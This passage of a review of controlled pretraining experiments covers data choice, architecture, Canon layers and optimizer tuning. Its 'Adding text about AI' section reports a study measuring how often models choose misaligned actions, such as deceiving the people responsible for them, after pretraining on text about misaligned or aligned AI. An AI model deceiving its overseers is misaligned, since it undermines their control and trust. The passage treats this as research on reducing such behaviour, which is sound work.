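The compute needed to predict the ranking of corpora varied widely by benchmark. Very small models were enough for ARC Easy, but HellaSwag required far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guessing until the models were close to the target model's scale. Magnusson and colleagues explain much of this variation by comparing how far apart the corpora score with how much one corpus's score varies between seeds. A benchmark is useful for choosing data when the differences between corpora are large relative to the variation between seeds.

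Small models fail nearly every problem on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, so their accuracy shows almost nothing about their training data. When researchers instead measured the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, they could predict which of two datasets would produce the better full-size model for about 80% of pairs. This scoring method did not improve predictions on two mathematics benchmarks.

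All the multiple-choice scores used the cloze format, so a model's exposure to lettered options during training should distort them less. But DataDecide only covers models up to 1 billion parameters, trained at one ratio of tokens to parameters, and its 80% figure is the agreement between small and large models that were both trained with preset settings.

### open-sci-ref: one recipe across nine corpora

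Nezhurina and colleagues tested fewer corpora with longer runs. They trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters, most of them on 300 billion tokens and a few of the largest on 1 trillion. Within each size and token budget, they used the same tokenizer, architecture, training settings and tests for every corpus. The first version of the study covers eight corpora and the second, open-sci-ref-0.02, covers nine. Averages from the two versions shouldn't be mixed, since the model trained on 1 trillion tokens of DCLM, a filtered web corpus, averages 57% in the first and 64% in the second.

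The table gives the second version's ranking for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The last column shows how each rank changes when one of the 11 benchmarks is left out of the average.

| Corpus | Average score | Rank | Range of ranks with one benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 64% | 1 | 1 |
| DCLM | 59% | 2 | 2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% | 3 | 3–4 |
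| MixtureVitae | 56% | 4 | 3–7 |
| HPLT-2.0 | 56% | 5 | 4–5 |
| SlimPajama | 55% | 6 | 5–6 |
| Pile | 54% | 7 | 6–7 |
| Comma-0.1 | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| CommonCorpus-en | 47% | 9 | 9 |

The top two and bottom two places don't depend on any single benchmark, but the order in the middle does. The ranking was fairly stable across model sizes. For six established corpora, the rank correlation between the smallest and largest models was 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Adding MixtureVitae and Comma-0.1 lowered it to 0.74, mainly because MixtureVitae, a corpus of mostly permissively licensed text, rose from eighth place at 0.13 billion parameters to fourth at 1.7 billion. A team that tested only the smallest size would have rejected a corpus that came within about a point of FineWeb-Edu at the largest size.

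MixtureVitae also shows that training on the test task can affect a controlled experiment. It includes instruction and reasoning data, and its high ranking depends heavily on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test. Without CommonsenseQA, it falls to seventh. Nemotron-CC-HQ, the winner, contains generated text that resembles instructions, which Nezhurina and colleagues suggest helps with the format of MMLU. Their results for models trained on 1 trillion tokens allow a rough check. Nemotron-CC-HQ leads DCLM by 3 points and FineWeb-Edu by 7 over all 11 benchmarks, but these leads shrink to about 1 point and 2 points when MMLU and CommonsenseQA are excluded.

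Unless the difference is due to chance, the experiment still shows that the choice of corpus caused the higher scores. It does not show whether the corpus taught the model more or prepared it better for multiple choice, which is a question of construct validity. Chance is a real concern because the researchers did not measure variation between seeds. If that variation is similar to the 2 points that DataDecide found for some corpora, the differences of a point or less between third and sixth place mean little.

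### When the learning rate changes the winner

Nezhurina and colleagues chose their settings by experimenting on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, then used the same settings for every corpus. They acknowledge that the settings may fit those two corpora better than others. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this can matter.

One experiment compared the DCLM dataset with a version that had passed through a stricter filter against repetitive text, by training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each with two similar learning rates and three seeds. The original gave better validation loss and benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the strictly filtered version did better on both at the slightly higher rate. Both rates were ordinary choices, so two careful teams using the same data could have reached opposite conclusions about the filter.

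An approximation for a single training step shows how this can happen. Let η be the learning rate. One step on a corpus changes the validation loss by about

Δ ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well the direction of the step, which depends on the corpus, agrees with the direction that would reduce the validation loss. The second term measures curvature, or how far the loss bends away from a straight line along that step. In an invented example, corpus A has a = 10 and b = 200, and corpus B has a = 9 and b = 100. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.090 and B by 0.085, so A is better. At 0.03, A lowers it by 0.210 and B by 0.225, so B is better, because A's step has the better direction but curvature reduces its gain more when the step is large.

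This raises the question of what "better data" should mean. With D for the corpus, λ for the hyperparameters and ℓ for the validation loss, the two candidates are:

- With shared settings, the better corpus has the lower ℓ(D; λ₀), where λ₀ is the same for all.
- With separate tuning, the better corpus has the lower minimum of ℓ(D; λ) over all the settings λ that the team can afford to try.

Wang and colleagues argue for tuning the training settings separately for each corpus, because a developer who picks a corpus will then tune the training to fit it. They criticize DataDecide for using fixed settings even in its largest models, which means its 80% may not apply to models tuned for their data. Nezhurina and colleagues defend shared settings because, if a team searches harder for good settings on one corpus than on another, the difference in effort becomes a confounder and the models are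 less useful as common reference points. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Developers choosing data for a large run need to compare separately tuned models, while researchers measuring the effect of swapping corpora under one recipe need shared settings and should state the recipe.

Tuning every small model separately would take a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. In the approximation above, the curvature term contains η², so it almost vanishes when η is tiny, and the ranking then depends mainly on a. The resulting models perform poorly because they learn so slowly, but they only need to rank the corpora correctly. Wang and colleagues also proved a version of the result for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network that is easier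 to analyze.

They tested the method on 23 corpora that differed in their sources, quality filters and treatment of repetition. For the large models, they searched a grid of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), and kept the best result for each corpus. The project took more than 20,000 training runs. With ordinary learning rates, corpus rankings from three kinds of small model correlated below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters. With tiny learning rates, the correlations rose above 0.92. They also rose for nearly all the individual text types and benchmarks.

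These results are strong for the range tested, but they stop at 1 billion parameters and cover only single-pass training. How well any small run can predict a frontier model is a broader extrapolation problem. The main measure may also favor the method, because validation loss after training at a tiny learning rate largely reflects how closely a corpus resembles the validation text. That text came from the Pile, which also supplied 10 of the 23 training sets. The improvement on benchmarks is therefore more reassuring than the correlation for validation loss.

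### Taking dangerous topics out

Control over data also lets researchers investigate where particular knowledge or behavior comes from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model stays ignorant of a dangerous biology topic if its developer removes that topic from the training text. With a released model, they could only have tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

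The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. The others had the same architecture and token count, but the researchers applied stricter or looser filters to their data at each stage. The strict filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents. To keep the token count equal, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models. The filters tended to remove too much, so the treatment also removed some harmless documents.

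The test used questions about related knowledge that is not itself dangerous. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice benchmark, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a cloze version.

| Outcome | Unfiltered model | Four filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| Topic knowledge, multiple choice | 43% | 34–37% |
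| Topic knowledge, cloze | 36% | 24–27% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56% | 56–58% |

On the cloze questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, including further training on 300 million tokens about the topic. They could still use such information when the prompt supplied it, so the experiment shows an effect only on what a model has learned.

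O'Brien and colleagues list one model for each combination of filters and report no repeats of pretraining with new seeds. Their error bars come from repeating the attacks on finished models. The agreement among the four filtered models partly makes up for the lack of repeated pretraining. Averaged over the two kinds of question, their scores were within about a point of one another and 9 or 10 points below the unfiltered model's. However, all four are compared with the same unfiltered model, so an unusual baseline would distort every estimate.

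Other scores in the study show why repeats would be useful. On Lambada, the last-word test, the unfiltered model scored 47%. Two models with the same strict pretraining filter but different mid-training filters scored 47% and 54%. A filter for one biology topic has no obvious way to produce a 7-point difference on that test. The difference may be due to chance or to the text that replaced the removed documents.

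### Adding text about AI

Many texts on the web describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose the same behavior. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training. They took their baseline from the *Deep Ignorance* project.

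Their test has 4,174 questions. Each puts an AI assistant in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offers it two actions. The aligned action respects the intentions of the people responsible for the system, while the misaligned one might involve deceiving them. An AI model wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. For each question based on an article, but not for those based on textbooks, the team generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and a similar number in which it takes the misaligned one.

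| Model | Change to the data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | most text about AI removed, other text repeated to fill the gap | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned text added | about 1% extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned text added | about 1% extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

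The last two models give the cleanest comparison because they trained on the same amount of generated text about the same situations, and the text differed mainly in what the AI did. They differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. The other comparisons change more than one variable. For instance, the last two models trained on 1% more tokens than the unfiltered one, and the filtered model trained on more repeated text because the filter removed about 9% of pretraining documents.

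The team wrote the added documents from the article questions, so the 9% on those questions partly reflects practice for the test. The textbook questions are a better measure because none of the documents came from them, and the effect on them was nearly as large. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. The results show that pretraining text changes which option a model picks for an AI assistant, but not how a more capable model would act with tools and a long task.

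Tice and colleagues did not repeat the runs with other seeds because each took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips. Their error bars reflect eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, not differences between seeds. The 36-point drop from the unfiltered model is far larger than the seed effects DataDecide found on ordinary benchmarks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, especially since it did not appear on the textbook questions.

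Some of the team's additional models address part of this uncertainty. The team started these models from the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint and added the generated text only in mid-training or afterward. The models therefore shared every chance event of pretraining with the baseline, and the aligned text still lowered the rate of misaligned choices.

The team then gave all four main models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added aligned text. The model with added misaligned text now did better than the unfiltered one, with or without that prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. They pretrained each model only once, so they can't rule out chance, but they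 would have missed the reversal if they had tested only the base models.

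## Architecture: what a fair comparison requires

Training two architectures from scratch on the same data removes differences in training data, the largest confounder in comparisons of released models. Other confounders remain because researchers still have to set a learning rate for each design, decide which resources to hold equal, and pick a test that can detect a difference. Most large language models are versions of the Transformer, a 2017 design that alternates attention layers with feedforward networks, which process each token separately. Architecture researchers therefore often test whether a change to the Transformer improves it.

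### Published improvements in a shared codebase

By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why by re-implementing many of these changes in one codebase. They trained every variant on the same web text for the same number of steps, with nearly identical hyperparameters. They also tried to keep each variant close to the 223-million-parameter baseline in either parameter count or number of arithmetic operations.

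Most of the changes brought little or no improvement. Some of the helpful ones were small, such as a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside the feedforward network), and others made the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes came from the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used, which suggests that a published gain can depend on details of the original implementation.

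Programming errors could also produce this pattern, so the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the new implementation was correct. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. The team tried 25 other configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and only two beat its first result. The best loss was 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. This check covered only one design among dozens. The team also argued that a useful change should work without special tuning. That is a sensible requirement for developers adding a change to an existing recipe, but it favors the baseline, because people developed the standard settings for designs like it.

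Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and an unmodified baseline. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens each, with the same settings throughout, and averaged scores across 12 benchmarks. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, two changes were significantly better than the baseline and five were significantly worse. One of the two improvements was Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero and gained 0.9 points. The other, HybridNorm, rearranges the normalization steps that keep a network's internal numbers in a steady range. It gained 0.7 points, but at 3 billion parameters its training broke down with all three seeds.

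The 3-billion-parameter runs don't fit the paper's title very well. Zhao and colleagues trained seven of the more promising changes at that size without the runs becoming unstable, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. However, they had only one baseline run at that size, and an unlucky baseline would have made all seven changes look good. HybridNorm failed under this training recipe, but a lower learning rate might have kept it stable. Like Nezhurina and colleagues, the team used shared settings so that unequal tuning effort wouldn't confound the comparison.

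The small size of the models tested also limits the negative results. Two of the five harmful changes were hyper-connections and attention residuals, which add new links between layers. Their inventors had reported gains in far larger models, and Zhao and colleagues tested a version of hyper-connections that left out part of the original design. The most useful negative result is that validation loss can greatly understate the harm a change does. Replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid function raised validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points.

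### Small synthetic tests

An experiment can also miss a difference because it is too noisy. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained the same Transformer with eight seeds at the scale universities usually use to compare architectures, 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Scores varied by up to 4 points on Lambada, 3 on BoolQ and 9 on FDA, a retrieval test. Most of the designs he wanted to compare differed by less than that.

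He therefore built what he calls a synthetic playground, a set of five artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In the task for reasoning depth, the model reads a shuffled list of links, such as C→A, D→B, A→D and B→C, and has to say what comes two steps after B without writing out the step in between. (The answer is A.) The real lists have up to 375 links, and the hardest questions take 16 steps. In the other tasks, models have to:

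- list everything an item depends on, in a valid order;
- memorize facts from invented biographies;
- do multi-step arithmetic without writing anything down;
- produce sentences that obey an artificial grammar.

The models train from scratch on one task at a time and have roughly 100 million parameters or fewer. Because the training data contains plenty of examples of the skill, differences between designs can be very large. An ordinary Transformer scored almost zero on four-step questions, while one with added components called Canon layers scored above 50% on eight-step questions. A run takes 10 to 128 hours on one H100 chip, whereas training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000 hours on the faster H200.

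These tests measure how quickly a design learns a skill from ideal data. They can't show whether the same design would do better after training on web text, which is a question of external validity.

Part 4.1 also shows how easily a baseline can become unfair by accident. One of the designs it compared was gated linear attention (GLA). In the spring of 2025, GLA's public library reduced the default spread of the random starting weights from 0.02 to 0.006. Allen-Zhu found that this made GLA worse and restored the old value, as the library's maintainers also did in May. Anyone who compared a new design against GLA with the default setting in those weeks would have used a weakened baseline without knowing it.

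### Canon layers at full scale

To find out whether the playground's predictions hold for real text, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. He released the code and results by December 2025 and finished writing the paper, Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, later. Its main treatment is the addition of Canon layers. A Transformer normally moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token needs something from the word just before it. A Canon layer provides a direct route by adding a weighted sum of nearby tokens:

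h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers representing the token at position t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The full version has Canon layers at four points in every Transformer layer and adds only 0.07–0.15% to the parameter count.

The study also covers the linear models GLA, Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and Mamba2. A Transformer stores a record of every token it has processed, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. A linear model compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, so the computation per token stays constant.

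Allen-Zhu controlled four aspects of the comparison, including the training data. All 64 models trained on the same high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus. This matters because in Nvidia's own 8-billion-parameter runs, the average score on ten benchmarks differed by 7 points between that corpus and FineWeb-Edu, far more than any effect of Canon layers.

He tuned the baselines as well as the new designs. After a wide search, he trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates. As a check, he compared his ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer with a similar one that Nvidia had trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. His scored about 62.6 and Nvidia's 60.1. The two scores come from different evaluation runs, but they make it unlikely that Canon layers were compared with a badly trained baseline.

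The third control was to match resources and data order. Each pair of Transformers, one with Canon layers and one without, had the same seed, depth, width, tokenizer and batches of text. The linear models were harder to match because their usual versions differ in more than how they update their memory. GLA normally has a third of its parameters in the memory layers, while GDN has half and a memory 1.5 times as large. Allen-Zhu gave all three linear designs the same parameter split and memory size. For Mamba2, this meant replacing half of its memory layers with feedforward networks, so the results apply to that altered version. He also changed one part of GLA and GDN that used many parameters, and named the new versions GLA5 and GDN2.

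The linear models read the same batches in the same order, so the small bumps in their loss curves line up. This made it possible to spot a run whose curve stopped matching the others after about 50 billion tokens, probably because a restart had changed its data order.

Finally, he tested only base models. Post-training would have added its own data and noise, and a difference between finished models could have come from either stage. But these runs don't show how much of any difference between base models would survive post-training.

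### Results of the 64 runs

Canon layers improved the Transformer in all four settings. The table gives the average of 13 standard benchmarks, and MMLU separately.

| Parameters and tokens | Average without Canon | Average with Canon | MMLU without Canon | MMLU with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
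| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU accuracy with about 28% fewer tokens. Other reasonable ways of reading the curves give 26% to 34%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the curves are noisier, and the estimated reduction for 1 trillion tokens ranges from 21% to 46%.

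At 100 billion tokens, adding Canon layers had shown no clear benefit on standard benchmarks. The larger runs revealed a gain that this earlier experiment had missed, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier result that Canon layers help only with artificial puzzles. The larger runs used at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, and Allen-Zhu says he can't tell which of the two made the gain detectable.

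The linear models show how a comparison can lead researchers to credit the wrong component. GDN differs from GLA mainly in a rule for correcting what is already in memory. Without Canon layers, GDN2 beat GLA5 at every size, by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the standard average. With Canon layers, the two were never more than 0.3 points apart. Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's correction rule mostly helps by mixing neighboring tokens, which Canon layers do more simply. The near-tie supports this conclusion, but two designs can reach the same score in different ways, and GDN2 still led by 1 point on MMLU at the largest size.

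On the standard average, linear models GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon layers beat even the improved Transformer at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a very simple retrieval test. Each prompt stated the birth years of five people and asked for the first person's. With no other text between the statements, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between them, the Transformers stayed above 99%, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%.

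The difference is clearest in two particular 8-billion-parameter models, trained at the same learning rate:

| Model | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | Birth year found among 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with Canon layers | 67.1% | 98.2% |
| GDN2 with Canon layers | 67.9% | 68.2% |

Knowledge and common-sense benchmarks mostly test what a model has stored in its weights, so they barely measure how well it retrieves details from its input. A popular retrieval test also hid much of the difficulty, because it asks for a "special magic number" placed in ordinary text. Such an odd sentence is easier to pick out and remember than a detail like a birth year, which resembles the text around it.

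In the playground, Transformers learned multi-step reasoning faster than linear models did. This is one of the playground's main predictions for larger models, and it remains untested. In the large runs, Allen-Zhu stated three people's birth years, said that three others were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Nearly every model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, so the experiment can't show which design learns the skill better.

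### Weak points of the study

Allen-Zhu invented Canon layers and also chose the baselines, the tests and the training settings. The comparison with Nvidia's model is a good answer to the worry about a weak baseline. He has published the recipes, code, scores and training curves for all 64 runs, but only the 16 Transformers' weights, so running a new test on the linear models would require retraining them. The evidence that GLA5 and GDN2 improve on the original GLA and GDN comes from runs that he mentions but doesn't report. The retrieval result is easier to trust because it counts against linear models that he had worked to improve.

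Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with new seeds. Each 8-billion-parameter run took about 40,000 H200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000, and Allen-Zhu argues that a second learning rate provides a second run while also testing whether the tuning was adequate. Transformers with Canon layers outperformed those without them in all eight comparisons at matching learning rates. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

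If Canon layers made no difference, they would win all eight comparisons by chance about once in 256 tries. The true probability is somewhat higher because runs in the same setting share a data order, so the comparisons aren't fully independent. Nobody has measured how much the average varies between seeds at this scale, but in the much smaller runs of Zhao and colleagues, a similar average had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. A consistent gain of around a point is therefore probably real, though there is little evidence for its exact size at 8 billion parameters.

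The summary tables take each model's best score on each benchmark across its learning rates, which inflates the averages. Suppose one run scores 60 and 62 on two tests, and another scores 62 and 60. Both average 61, but taking the best score on each test gives 62. Each model had the same number of runs with and without Canon layers, so the inflation should largely cancel out in that comparison, and the run-by-run results show the same gain. It cancels less well between Transformers and linear models because, at the two smaller sizes, the linear models had three runs and the Transformers had two.

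Those two groups were also trained differently. The Transformers read text in stretches of 4,096 tokens, while the linear models read 16,384 tokens at a time at 1.3 billion parameters, 12,288 at 3 billion and 4,096 at 8 billion. The linear models also used smaller batches and took two to three times as many steps to process the same number of tokens. Allen-Zhu replies that these differences favor the linear models, which makes the evidence of their poor retrieval more convincing. He is right, but the same advantage may explain his other finding, that the linear models slightly outperform Transformers on standard benchmarks.

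The Transformers with Canon layers also applied position encoding to only a quarter of the usual dimensions. The large runs don't separate the two changes, so the figures in the table reflect their combined effect. Canon layers are likely responsible for much of the gain, since in the playground they helped even with the full position encoding.

### Small choices and long texts

Developers usually teach a model to handle long texts near the end of pretraining, long after they have fixed its architecture. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues tested whether ordinary architectural choices affect how well this works. At the Allen Institute, they trained OlmPool, a set of 26 Transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All the models used the same tokenizer and learning-rate schedule, and read the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, followed by 10 billion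 tokens of long documents.

The models differed in four choices that the developers of Llama, Qwen or Olmo models had made:

- normalizing the queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares to decide which earlier tokens matter;
- sharing keys and values among several attention heads, which saves memory when the model runs;
- letting three of every four layers see only the latest 4,096 tokens;
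- pretraining on stretches of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

On HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, although the models had looked almost alike before the long-text training. Their scores on ordinary short benchmarks accounted for only 17% of the later variation, whereas the number of the four choices a model included accounted for 67%. The choices also compounded, so testing each one separately could have missed the harm of combining them. Restricting most layers to recent tokens lowered the score by about 1 point in models whose attention heads had their own keys and values, but by an average of 9 points in models whose heads shared them.

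More training on long documents didn't remove the differences. After 50 billion tokens of this training, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. Researchers had already noticed that Llama 3 adapts well to long texts, but Meta hasn't disclosed its training data, so they couldn't tell whether the data or the architecture was responsible. The OlmPool models were all trained on the same data, and the Llama 3 design was still among the best. The training settings came from Olmo 3, so they are unlikely to have favored Llama.

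Bertsch and colleagues couldn't hold the starting weights completely fixed, because designs with different parts need different sets of weights. They reused the same starting weights where possible and trained four pairs of models that differed only in their starting weights. One pair scored 42.9 and 47.4. That 4.5-point gap is larger than the 1 or 2 points they report for some individual design choices, so those small effects are uncertain. The 26-point range across the whole set is far too large for starting weights to explain. Training the 26 models took about 170,000 hours on H100 chips, roughly as much as four of Allen-Zhu's largest runs.

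### Equal size, equal compute or equal speed

Sharing keys and values also removes parameters, so Bertsch and colleagues widened the feedforward networks to bring the total back to about the same level. That kept the models the same size, but it made a second change to the architecture. Every comparison of designs involves some choice like this, because two designs rarely match in parameters, compute and running speed at once. Narang and colleagues recorded all three for each of their variants:

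| Model | Parameters | Operations | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with 12 layers | 223 million | 11.1 trillion | 3.50 |
| 24 layers with narrower feedforward networks | 224 million | 11.1 trillion | 3.33 |
| 6 layers with wider feedforward networks | 223 million | 11.1 trillion | 3.70 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 million | 40.0 trillion | 0.88 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 million | 11.7 trillion | 3.18 |

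The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it does a lot of computing with few parameters. If its operations grew in proportion to its parameters, enlarging it to the baseline's 223 million parameters would take about 106 trillion operations, nearly ten times the baseline's 11.1 trillion. Shrinking it to match the baseline's operations would leave it with about 23 million parameters, a tenth as many. The Switch Transformer, by contrast, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so at 223 million parameters it would do only about a fifth of the baseline's computing.

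Models with the same number of parameters and operations can still train at different speeds. The 6-layer and 24-layer models are almost equal in both, but the 6-layer model completes 11% more steps per second, so it would train on 11% more text in the same time. Shrinking the 24-layer model until it ran as fast would give it fewer parameters and operations.

Speed also depends on the software. Canon layers add only 0.07% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Transformer, but Allen-Zhu's first implementation made each training step about 13% slower. If the model needed 30% fewer tokens, it would have saved only 21% of the training time (0.70 × 1.13 = 0.79). Allen-Zhu later merged the Canon calculations with neighboring operations, and the slowdown fell to 2–3% in a test with a 4-billion-parameter model. If the slowdown is equally small at 8 billion parameters, the time saved would be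 about 28%. The new software changed neither the architecture nor its accuracy per token, so a comparison at equal training time is valid only for the software and chips used in the test.

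## Learning rates, optimizers and other training settings

Two models can have the same data, size and speed, while one has training settings that suit it much better than the other's do. Anyone who can afford to train the models can choose these settings, but the best values differ from model to model, and finding them takes many training runs.

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of text into changes to its weights. The usual one is AdamW, which adapts the size of the change to each weight separately. Besides a learning rate (the size of each change) and a batch size (the amount of text behind it), nearly every run needs three other settings:

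- Warmup is an opening period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak.
- The decay schedule is the plan for lowering the learning rate again later.
- Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

The best values shift with the size of the model and the length of training. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models of four sizes at a range of learning rates. They then fitted a formula for the best rate η*, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

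η* = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

The best learning rate falls by about 40% when the number of parameters increases tenfold, and by about 55% when the amount of data does. These figures apply to AdamW with one batch size, one family of architectures and a learning rate that stays constant after warmup. A different optimizer would need its own formula.

### How an under-tuned baseline creates a speedup

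Suppose a researcher invents an optimizer. It has no established settings, so the researcher tries dozens and keeps the best. The baseline uses AdamW with settings from an earlier paper. Both models have the same architecture and train on the same data, and the new optimizer reaches a lower loss. The researcher meant to compare optimizers but searched for good settings only for the new one, so the lower loss may be partly or entirely due to the search.

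In an invented example, a researcher compares AdamW at an inherited learning rate with a tuned optimizer that is equally good. Each optimizer reaches a loss of 3.20 at its best learning rate, 0.004, and at a rate n halvings or doublings away, the loss is 0.01n² higher. The inherited rate for AdamW is 0.0005, three halvings too low, so its loss is 3.29. If AdamW would need twice the data to reach 3.20 at that rate, the researcher will report a twofold speedup for the other optimizer, even though it is no better than AdamW.

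In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) traced the AdamW baseline in several papers on new optimizers to the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. On a model with about 100 million parameters, they made AdamW up to twice as fast by tuning only the recipe's learning rate. Researchers had claimed about the same speedup for many of the new optimizers.

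Comparing two optimizers with the same settings can be unfair to one of them. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while the similar optimizer Lion needs about 0.6. A researcher who used 0.1 for both would understate how well Lion can perform.

### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternative optimizers with the same kind of hyperparameter search. They trained Llama-style models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, all on the same data mix. They used one to eight times as many training tokens as the Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

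For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. In six more combinations, they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed. A full search for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the settings for that size from the smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

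Wen and colleagues measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used. No optimizer exceeded a speedup of 1.4. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, process each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. Their speedup shrank to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. After the longest training at that size, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon 67.0%. Soap's inventors had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and the speedup of 1.4 they claimed was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

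The optimizers' ranking also changed during training and with the amount of data. Loss curves crossed as the learning rate decayed, so an optimizer with a lower loss than another halfway through training could end with a higher one. Muon performed best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, did better at eight times.

Even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the setup is wrong. The paper introducing the optimizer Sophia compared it with AdamW at a tuned learning rate, but the code didn't fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with proper shuffling. In their own setup, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below 500 million parameters.

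Because the search changed one setting at a time, it may have missed settings that work well only in combination, and its token counts don't reflect how long each step takes. Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, produced a different ranking, with the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size. Semenov's team did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which suit a handful of chips, while Wen's team used at least 400,000 on a larger cluster. Mars and AdEMAMix average out noise, which helps most with small batches. If this explanation is right, the hardware a laboratory owns can influence which optimizer it finds best.

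### Later tests of Muon

Muon has received the most attention since then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it, and repeats the claim that it is about twice as efficient as AdamW. These models show that Muon works at that scale, but developers can't measure the gain unless they also train a comparable model with AdamW.

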